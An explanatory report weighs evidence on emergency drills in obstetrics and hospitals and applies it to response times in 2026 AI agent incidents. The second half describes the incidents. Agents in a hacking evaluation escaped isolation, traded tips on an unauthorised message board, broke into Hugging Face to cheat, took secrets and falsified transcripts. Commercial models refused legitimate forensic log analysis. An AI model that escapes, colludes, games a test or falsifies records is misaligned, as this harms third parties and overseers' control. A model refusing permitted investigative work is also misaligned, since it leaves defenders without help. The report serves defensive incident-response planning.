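The response time in real emergencies fell after team training, and none of the cyber studies has an equivalent result. This response time corresponds to time to contain in a cyber incident, so it doesn't show whether training helped staff recognise an emergency sooner.

*Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*, another review, by Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues (2025), gives the other results. Teams took steps to relieve pressure on the umbilical cord in 82% of cases after training, compared with 35% before. The share of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth fell from 6.5% to zero, but 6.5% was only about two babies, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

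The Southmead study also had no comparison hospital, and other things may have changed over the 15 years. Its researchers helped develop PROMPT, which maternity units buy under licence. The University of Bristol's *Delivering better birthdays* describes the cut in delivery time as 50%, but a fall from 25 minutes to 14.5 is 42%.

In *The effect of a multidisciplinary obstetric emergency team training program*, Copson, Calvert and colleagues (2016) didn't find the same improvement after a different course. They compared 31 cord prolapses before training with 64 afterwards. Staff kept better records, but the time to delivery didn't change, and significantly more babies were in poor condition at five minutes. This study had more cases than the Bristol one, so small numbers are not an obvious explanation. However, if the hospital was already fast, it would have had less to gain.

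*Effect of in situ simulation training for emergency caesarean section* reports that after a Chinese hospital drilled emergency caesareans on its own ward, real deliveries became faster and babies were in better condition one minute after birth. Even the untrained group was faster than hospitals in other studies. The researchers suggest this may be because the surgical team is on call around the clock and midwives also hand over the instruments. Other hospitals could copy these staffing decisions without holding a drill.

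Faster delivery doesn't always measurably help the baby. *Decision-to-delivery interval and neonatal outcomes in intrapartum umbilical cord prolapse* found no significant correlation between the time to delivery and the acidity of the baby's cord blood in 12 years of cases at one hospital. High acidity is a sign that the baby lacked oxygen. Most of the babies did well, so faster delivery may have been able to prevent little harm.

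### Shoulder dystocia, and two ways to misread an improvement

In shoulder dystocia, the baby's head is born but a shoulder gets stuck behind the mother's pelvis. Pulling too hard can damage the brachial plexus, the nerves that control the arm. Draycott, Crofts and colleagues (2008) found that these injuries became much rarer at Southmead after training. Papageorgiou and colleagues report a fall from 9.3% to 2.3% of cases in their text and from 12.0% to 3.8% in a table, and both are falls of at least two thirds. Crofts and colleagues (2016) followed the hospital for 12 years and found that the rate had fallen further, to 1.4%.

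A percentage of cases can fall simply because trained staff diagnose more mild ones. At Southmead, diagnoses rose from 2.0% of births to 3.3%. Dividing the injuries in the review's table by all births removes this problem:

```
1996–1999:  39 injuries / 15,908 births = 24.5 per 10,000
2001–2004:  10 injuries / 13,117 births =  7.6 per 10,000
2009–2012:   8 injuries / 17,073 births =  4.7 per 10,000
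```

The improvement was therefore real, at about 80%, although the calculation can't show how much of it came from training.

The results from Hannover Medical School in Germany are much less clear. *Impact of Introducing PROMPT on Permanent Brachial Plexus Injury* reports that diagnoses almost doubled after training, while injuries fell from 7 of 48 cases to 1 of 23 (p = 0.26). Cases in which the baby was short of oxygen rose from 3 of 48 to 4 of 23. The fall in injuries and the rise in oxygen shortage could both be due to chance. Papageorgiou and several colleagues work at this hospital, and their review claims that it "substantially reduced adverse outcomes", but these numbers don't support a claim that strong.

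A company could make the same mistake with AI incidents. After an exercise, staff may report more of the minor incidents that take five minutes to fix. The average time to contain an incident would then fall even if serious incidents took as long as before. The company should therefore compare incidents of similar severity.

Before-and-after comparisons can also overstate the benefit of training that starts after an unusually bad period. *Impact of Structured Shoulder Dystocia Training on Rates of Neonatal Injuries* (Saylor, Dria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Texas hospital that began training after its neonatal intensive care unit raised concerns about rising injuries. The injury rate then fell from 0.45% of deliveries to 0.18% (p = 0.097). A hospital that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, with or without training. Likewise, a company that holds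 its first exercise after its worst incident will probably find its next incident less severe, even if the exercise did not help.

### The randomised trials

TOSTI, a Dutch trial, randomly assigned maternity units to team training at a simulation centre. The aim was to train the team as a whole instead of each person separately (van de Ven, Houterman and colleagues, 2010, *Reducing errors in health care*). *Ten years of simulation-based shoulder dystocia training* (Dahlberg, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) mentions a Dutch trial, almost certainly this one, in which a single day of off-site training did not reduce obstetric complications overall.

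Papageorgiou and colleagues report that injuries from shoulder dystocia halved, although the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.25 to 0.99) only just excludes no effect. But more women with severe bleeding after birth had large transfusions, a hysterectomy or a procedure to block the bleeding artery. The researchers argued that the course had encouraged staff to treat bleeding more actively, and they left severe bleeding out of the combined outcome they used to calculate cost-effectiveness. Their explanation may well be right, but leaving out severe bleeding also removed the outcome that had apparently got worse.

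Exercises for AI incidents could easily produce a similar dispute. If staff shut down agents twice as often after training, they might be responding better or overreacting. Somebody would have to review the individual shutdowns to tell which.

The Scottish trial, THISTLE, tested PROMPT itself in 12 large maternity units. All were due to get the training, but the researchers randomly assigned four units to each of three start dates, six months apart, so that units still waiting could serve as a comparison (Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues, *THISTLE*, 2017). Each unit sent four staff on a two-day course, and those staff then trained their colleagues.

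The main outcome was the share of babies who scored below 7 on the Apgar scale, which rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10, five minutes after birth. In Bristol, low scores had fallen from 0.86% of births to 0.44% after training. In Scotland they rose from 1.32% to 1.59% across 87,204 births. Papageorgiou and colleagues therefore list the trial under "worsened outcomes", but the before-and-after comparison does not adjust for changes over time unrelated to training. After adjusting for these, the trial's researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.01), which leans towards a benefit.

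Even that apparent benefit probably didn't come from the training. Some units started early or late, and two never started. When the researchers used the actual start dates, the odds ratio was 1.01, which is almost exactly no effect. If PROMPT had caused the improvement, this analysis should have shown it at least as clearly. The University of Aberdeen summarises the result as no impact from the training "as implemented".

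Those two words matter because several units left out parts of the course, and the researchers thought the units probably had not trained 90% to 95% of their staff within a year, as successful hospitals had. PROMPT might still work when a hospital does all of it. But a manager has to decide on the version staff will get, and the Scottish results are better evidence of that than results from an enthusiastic hospital that invented the course. The research team also included some of PROMPT's developers, who had no obvious reason to want this result.

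Response time was not the main outcome of either trial. A Cochrane review by Merriel and colleagues (2019) covered 11 trials of interactive training for life-threatening emergencies, with about 2,000 staff and more than 300,000 patients. According to Papageorgiou and colleagues, the review found that training may make little or no difference to survival, and that its effects on clinical practice and the organisation of care were very uncertain.

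One reason may be that skills don't help when other things, such as drugs, are missing. *Effects of emergency obstetric care training on maternal and perinatal outcomes* describes a study by Varghese and colleagues that compared four sites with training and four without. Staff knew more and performed better in tests after training, but did not get better at recognising and managing real complications. The researchers blamed staff turnover and unreliable supplies of drugs.

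### Cardiac arrests

Hospitals also stage mock cardiac arrests, or "mock codes", on their wards. *Improved Code Team Performance and Outcomes* describes a programme that began in 2015 in a unit for children with heart disease. Over the following years, the time to the first dose of epinephrine (adrenaline) fell in both simulated and actual arrests. More children regained a heartbeat and survived to leave hospital.

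This study is unusually useful because it measured the same interval in drills and in real emergencies. But it followed only one unit, so other changes in that unit's care may have contributed. It describes the results of earlier studies of mock codes in children's hospitals as mixed, and notes that those programmes covered many wards. Mock codes take a lot of staff time, so the study suggests holding them where arrests are relatively common. For a company, that would mean drilling the staff responsible for AI agents with broad permissions before those who run a chatbot.

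*The Impact of Mock Code Simulation on the Resuscitation Practice* describes mock codes at a children's hospital in Riyadh. Organisers run them two or three times a month, at random times and places, and announce them as real, so staff can't prepare for them. Each of the hospital's ten units still has a drill only about once every four months.

### The Manchester bombing

In March 2017, health services in Greater Manchester held two exercises to prepare for a mass-casualty attack. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mostly commanders. A week later, Exercise Socrates simulated, in real time, a bombing and gun attack at the airport with 187 casualties. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

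Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, surveyed healthcare staff who had responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena attack or to two attacks in London that year. Of the 86 replies, 79 came from Manchester. The 36 people who had taken part in an exercise rated their own training higher on average than the other 50 did (3.61 compared with 3.06), but they did not rate their own performance significantly higher (4.06 compared with 3.94). Training was the only one of 18 measures on which the groups clearly differed.

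The researchers measured no response times and relied on what staff remembered months later, so they were wrong to call this "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. People who valued the exercises may also have been more likely to reply. Still, 86% of those who had attended Socrates, the realistic exercise, said it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with 38% for Elsa.

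The 21 interviews are more persuasive because they describe specific changes. Both exercises tested a draft plan that fixed in advance how many casualties each hospital would take. On the night of the incident, ambulance controllers followed the plan and didn't have to call hospitals to find beds. Staff had also corrected a problem with blood supplies that the Socrates exercise exposed. Both changes helped staff who had missed the exercises, which might be why they and the staff who took part rated the response so similarly.

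### Which conditions AI incidents share

In the more successful programmes, teams trained with the colleagues and equipment they would have in an emergency, repeated the training at least once a year, and practised procedures that everyone agreed on. But the idea that these conditions explain the success is mostly a guess, based on comparing programmes that differed in many ways. The Cochrane review found no consistent sign that the training location or the share of staff trained affected the results. In a randomised trial in south-west England, teams trained locally and teams trained at a high-technology centre did equally well in simulations.

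A company can train its own staff together, but some of the people it needs on the team may work for the model provider or a cloud company. If white-team members play the provider's support desk, the company's staff get some practice without the real support desk taking part.

Equipment changes are a bigger problem for AI teams than for hospitals. A delivery room changes little from year to year, while an AI agent may get a new tool or permission every week. A company should therefore repeat the drill after important changes as well as on a fixed schedule.

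Frequent repetition should be easier for a company. Releasing staff from work accounted for about 89% of the Southmead programme's annual cost of roughly €149,000, whereas two engineers can practise revoking credentials in half an hour. In the Dutch researchers' model, the benefits of a course faded after about three months. That model was about childbirth, but quarterly drills seem a sensible starting point.

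The last condition is the hardest to meet. In a cord prolapse, the cause is visible, everyone agrees that the baby must be delivered, and birth ends the emergency. When an agent misbehaves, staff may not know why, and they may disagree about whether to shut it down. Some individual procedures are nevertheless close to a medical drill once somebody has decided to act:

| Procedure | What counts as finished | Where the likeness ends |
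|---|---|---|
| Revoking an agent's credentials | Every credential fails when somebody tests it | The team may not know about all of them |
| Halting a training run | The run makes no more calculations or tool calls | Work the agent passed to other systems may continue |
| Switching to manual work | Essential tasks leave on time without the agent | Staff may no longer know how to do them |
| Reaching the model provider at night | A person with authority to help answers | The provider's staff may not have practised |

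The stand-down drill already combines the first two. Deciding whether an agent's behaviour is an incident, or whether stopping it would do more harm than letting it run, has no such endpoint. Practice might help people discuss these questions, but the obstetric results are not evidence that it would make their decisions faster or better.

Siassakos and colleagues (2011) watched 19 six-person teams treat a simulated case of eclampsia, a dangerous seizure in pregnancy. Teams that gave the necessary drug within ten minutes tended to declare the emergency aloud earlier and to confirm instructions. In a related analysis, members' knowledge test scores did not predict how efficient their team was. The two communication habits may carry over to AI incident response, where a team could practise declaring an incident before it knows the cause and repeating back the order to revoke access.

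How much time a drill can save depends on how long the drilled procedure takes. In the invented company that needed 160 minutes to stop an agent, acting and confirming took only 20. If a drill shortened that stage by 42%, as in Bristol, the company would save about eight minutes. Finding the owner and getting authority took far longer. Obstetric teams rarely face those delays because the people who can make the decision are already on the ward.

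## The AI incidents of 2026 as tests of readiness

Between July and October 2026, four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases in which their agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to the Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar. He thinks the true number is above 80 and that about half the incidents reached an outside party. Most of these cases have only one or two public dates. The main exception is the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, whose timeline is detailed enough to show how long each stage took.

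### One attack, two clocks

In early July, OpenAI used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. No model had solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck found ways past the isolation, traded tips on an unauthorised message board, and broke into Hugging Face to look for something that would help them cheat.

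The incident was a control incident for OpenAI and an intrusion by an unknown attacker for Hugging Face. Most of the times below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day but did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the response times rest largely on OpenAI's own account. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that both companies also revised their early statements.

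| Time (UTC) | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Wed 8 July, 00:06 | | Agents reach the open internet |
| Sat 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first read data from a production system | |
| Sat 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run a command there | |
| Mon 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that investigators recovered | |
| Thu 16 July | The company discloses the intrusion | |
| Fri 17 July | | Staff ask Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
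| Sun 19 July, 12:03 | | An alert reports odd activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| Sun 19 July, 17:37 | | Responders begin stopping the evaluation |
| Mon 20 July | The company learns who attacked it | Staff connect the two investigations |
| Tue 21 July | | The company discloses its agents' role |

### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face does not appear to have published the hour at which it detected the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says the company detected it earlier that week. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later technical report, adds that the agents' last action came after the security team cut network access. Readers can therefore calculate only the total time from the first harmful action to containment, and that total depends on which action they count as first.

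```
Time until the last known action (13 July, 14:14):

from the first action in the campaign (9 July, 02:28)    107 h 46 min
from the first data read (11 July, 04:38)                 57 h 36 min
from the first command (11 July, 16:07)                   46 h 07 min
```

The longest figure uses a start time from Hugging Face's technical report, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. It includes two days when the agents were mostly working through other organisations' systems. The middle figure is fairer to Hugging Face, which could hardly have noticed the agents before they entered its systems.

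That figure is well below Mandiant's median of 14 days for the intrusions it investigated, but these agents were noisy, with about 17,600 recorded actions. The attack was also slowing before it ended, from about 320 actions an hour on 11 July to about 80 an hour on 13 July, according to the daily counts in noze's summary. METR found that many agents' runs had stopped early on 12 July but could not determine why. Crediting the defenders with the whole decline could repeat the Swedish range researchers' mistake with their faulty attack tool.

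Hugging Face wrote that such attacks happen at machine speed, and part of this one did. The agents had working credentials for the company's production systems on their message board 26 minutes after the first data read, which is probably too fast for any human team to respond. But they then needed almost 13 hours to get from one compromised worker to administrative access across several clusters of machines. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and a team called in on Saturday might have interrupted it. One of the company's fixes was to make serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend alerts had not reliably done so.

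The accounts of detection seem to conflict. Hugging Face credits an AI-assisted system that correlated several signals and flagged the compromise. According to noze's summary, several security tools produced signals, but nobody raised their priority and the signals were never correlated while the attack was running. Both accounts could be true if the system correlated the signals only after the attack ended.

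After the attack, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse the attack records, but commercial models refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Few exercise writers would have thought of this problem. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and says it then did in hours what would usually take days. It has not said how much time it lost to the refusals.

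The analysis also showed that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, because the agents had disguised their traffic. A team that revoked only those secrets would have left the rest working. Hugging Face also began replacing other credentials as a precaution.

Hugging Face informed the public and law enforcement by 16 July, three days after the last known action. It still didn't know who had attacked it. It found out only the following week, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026).

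### OpenAI's response

The first of OpenAI's three alerts came before the attack on Hugging Face. On the evening of 26 June, agents in an earlier evaluation gained administrator control of a software service that OpenAI's agents shared. A monitoring tool raised an alarm less than 28 hours later, on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and a route further into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

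The agents' traffic knocked the service out late on 4 July, and a second alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running five hours and 26 minutes after they opened a security incident. Judged by the times most exercises measure, this was a good response. But the evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuild.

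The responders had closed the route they knew about. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the message board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. Yet the June responders had seen the board, and another OpenAI team had noticed similar activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

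The third alert came at about 5 a.m. on Sunday 19 July in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The agents had regained internet access eleven and a half days earlier. The alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems, and nothing yet connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the evaluation five hours and 34 minutes after it arrived. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account, which responders deleted shortly before 01:00 UTC on Monday.

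Stopping the models completely took much longer. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running the family of research models that drove the attack. Six days later, they found and shut down another copy. Similarly, the invented invoice agent's dashboard showed it as stopped while its queued work continued.

OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies had also been in touch on 17 July, when OpenAI was asking questions as a worried customer. If Hugging Face had already found the server name by then, sharing their findings might have revealed the connection three days sooner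 and prevented some of what happened on 19 July.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day. Its time to notify was under a day, but Hugging Face learned who was responsible nine days after the agents first got in. Other affected parties may have waited longer. According to Forlini, OpenAI acknowledged on 28 July that its agents had used four accounts on four outside services, and said it "would" notify the owners.

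### The other cases

Much less has been published about the other incidents, and several of the intervals come only from the Mitiga executive's article in TechRadar. By his account, OpenAI informed Australia 84 days after its agents got into the government's Medicare portal, and a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days, until about 28 September. He also writes that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. He attributes the 72-day figure to Anthropic but gives no source for the other two, so they need confirmation from the companies.

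On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a separate group of incidents in which its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). If the earliest breach was in April, the public learned of it 91 to 120 days later.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped the run. The company had published an account of the incident by 25 September.

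| Incident | Time to detect | Time to contain | Time to notify | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shared service, 26 June | Under 28 hours | About 8 days | Software's maker told 9 days after the first alert | OpenAI's monitoring tool |
| Hugging Face, its own clock | 58 hours, including containment | Included in the 58 hours | Public told 3 days after the last action | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring |
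| Hugging Face, OpenAI's clock | About 9 days | Attack already over | Same day | OpenAI's responders, while following up another alert |
| OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | Start unclear | 5 h 34 min until staff began stopping runs | No figure | OpenAI's monitoring tool |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | No figure | No figure | 84 days after the breach | No figure |
| Three organisations (Anthropic), from April | No figure | No figure | Public told 91 to 120 days after the earliest breach | No figure |
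| False police tip (Anthropic), 18 July | 72 days | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Three companies (Google), May | About 4 months to confirm | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | No figure | Run stopped, no time given | Public told within 5 days | No figure |

The 84 days should not be compared with OpenAI's same-day notice to Hugging Face, because the 84 days are counted from the breach and the same-day notice is counted from detection. OpenAI might have discovered the Medicare access on day 83 and told the government the next day, or it might have known for weeks. Slow detection and slow notification would need different exercises.

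Long delays also destroy evidence. Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, according to the TechRadar article. A government that learns of a breach on day 84 therefore has six days to save the first day's records, and a company that learns after four months has already lost them.

### Which wait was longest, and what might have exposed it

At OpenAI, the longest delay was between a warning and a decision. Responders began stopping the July evaluation more than three weeks after the alert of 27 June and nearly eight weeks after one team first noticed agents using a message board. Carrying out the decision took hours. It is unknown how the time at Hugging Face was divided between stages of the response. In the cases with the longest delays, the delay seems to have been in noticing the incident or telling the victim.

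A tabletop exercise could have exposed the problem behind the June decision. The organisers would have read out what the responders had found, then asked who may stop an evaluation and what would justify it. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who decides whether to pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart, so this was probably unclear in June. However, the players might have agreed that the run could continue, and unless someone challenged that decision, they would have practised the same mistake.

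A tabletop exercise would probably not have shown that information was not reaching the people who needed it, because they would all have been sitting together. A drill could test this better. The organisers could give one researcher a plausible report of agents passing messages to each other, then time how long the report takes to reach the person in charge of incident response.

An unannounced red-team test is the most useful exercise for checking whether staff notice an incident. A harmless test agent could have contacted an outside address from the research environment to show whether anyone responded. A weekend would have been the best time, because all three of OpenAI's alerts and most of the attack on Hugging Face came on a Saturday or Sunday.

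A stand-down drill of the kind Homeland Security News Wire describes would have tested the shutdown. OpenAI is now developing a tool that finds and halts evaluations by type of task or agent. If responders had no such tool in July, a drill with several harmless evaluations running at once could have exposed the gap and shown how long it took to find them all. It might also have revealed the copy that staff overlooked until 29 July.

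Only a range exercise with realistic attack records would have shown Hugging Face that its chosen AI models would refuse to help. In a discussion exercise, an analyst would have said "we'll have a model read the logs", and nobody would have checked whether the model would do it. A range could also test whether investigators trust an agent's own records too much. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, usually by making it appear that they had run a different command. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but responders in the first hour of an incident would not know which records to trust.

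All of this is easier to see in hindsight. A planner in June could have chosen from dozens of scenarios and might have spent the exercise on ransomware. Still, it was fairly predictable that an agent might escape its test environment during a test of how well agents can break into systems.

### What the companies had practised and what they changed

OpenAI's technical report does not describe any earlier rehearsal of its response. It mentions an existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan and existing red-teaming, but neither shows that anyone had practised stopping a runaway evaluation. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions no rehearsal either. OpenAI confirmed in October that it holds preparedness exercises, but did not say when they began or whether the responders on duty in July had taken part.

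These cases therefore cannot show whether practice had an effect. When a team's history of exercises is unknown, its slow response is not evidence that exercises fail or that more of them would have helped.

Most of the measures that followed were fixes to systems and rules. OpenAI expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring, which examines a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

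Under these limits, the alert of 19 July would have led to a pause by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. This estimate is generous, because the alert came from a different monitoring tool and someone would have had to answer it at five in the morning. The rule might have mattered even more in June, when the responders had a true alert and a fairly good explanation of it but let the run continue. The new rule requires a pause for any alert that responders can't dismiss as false, even if they can explain it.

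OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but the company improved its detection of this behaviour with hindsight and does not report how many false alarms the monitors raise. METR says the July evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents. If even one in a thousand set off a false alarm, staff would face dozens of pages and might learn to dismiss them quickly. Nor does an alert that reaches the security team guarantee that anybody stops the run, as the June alert showed.

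Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the agents had used, tightened the controls on its clusters and changed its paging. It also advised other defenders to choose an AI model for investigations in advance and check that it works. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI* (2026), Hugging Face joined an OpenAI programme that lets it test its defences with OpenAI's models.

None of these measures is a drill for responders. The closest are OpenAI's automated probes, which regularly test whether controls and alarms work, and its plan to have AI agents continuously attack its own systems. These would train responders only if OpenAI sometimes let the alarm reach the person on duty without saying it was a test. The 30-minute limits would make such a drill easy to score, since the white team would need only the times of the alert, the page and the pause.

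### Whether later responses were faster

OpenAI's staff seemed to get better at responding over the three alerts. After the first, they let the run continue. After the second, they took the affected service offline the same day, and after the third, they began stopping the evaluation within six hours. Nobody has reported an exercise between the alerts, so any learning probably came from the incidents themselves. But each incident was also more obviously serious than the last, which made it easier to decide on a shutdown. In the second, the service had already crashed, and in the third, agents were taking over the company's own machines.

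The September response looks better again, with a public account within five days. But the incident was smaller, and by then OpenAI had expanded its monitoring and become much more worried about agents escaping. The faster response could have come from practice, but also from the new monitors, the extra attention or the simpler facts. Better monitoring also detects minor incidents that nobody would have recorded in May, and these can lower the average response time, just as diagnosing more mild cases of shoulder dystocia can lower the injury rate.

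Recent incidents create another bias, because those that take longest to surface are not yet public. Suppose ten incidents happen every month, and five become public after ten days and the other five after 90. By the end of October, all ten of June's incidents are public, with a mean delay of 50 days, but only the five faster ones from September are, with a mean delay of ten days. Discovery seems to have become five times faster, although the actual delays have not changed. An incident in late September that took as long to surface as the Medicare breach would not become public until mid-December.

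Analysts could reduce this bias by comparing only incidents discovered within, say, 30 days, and waiting at least that long after each month ends before counting its incidents. They would then learn whether quick discoveries had become more common, but not how many incidents remained undiscovered. To learn anything about the effect of practice, they would also need each company to report which teams rehearsed, what they rehearsed and when, along with the times of its alerts, decisions and shutdowns.
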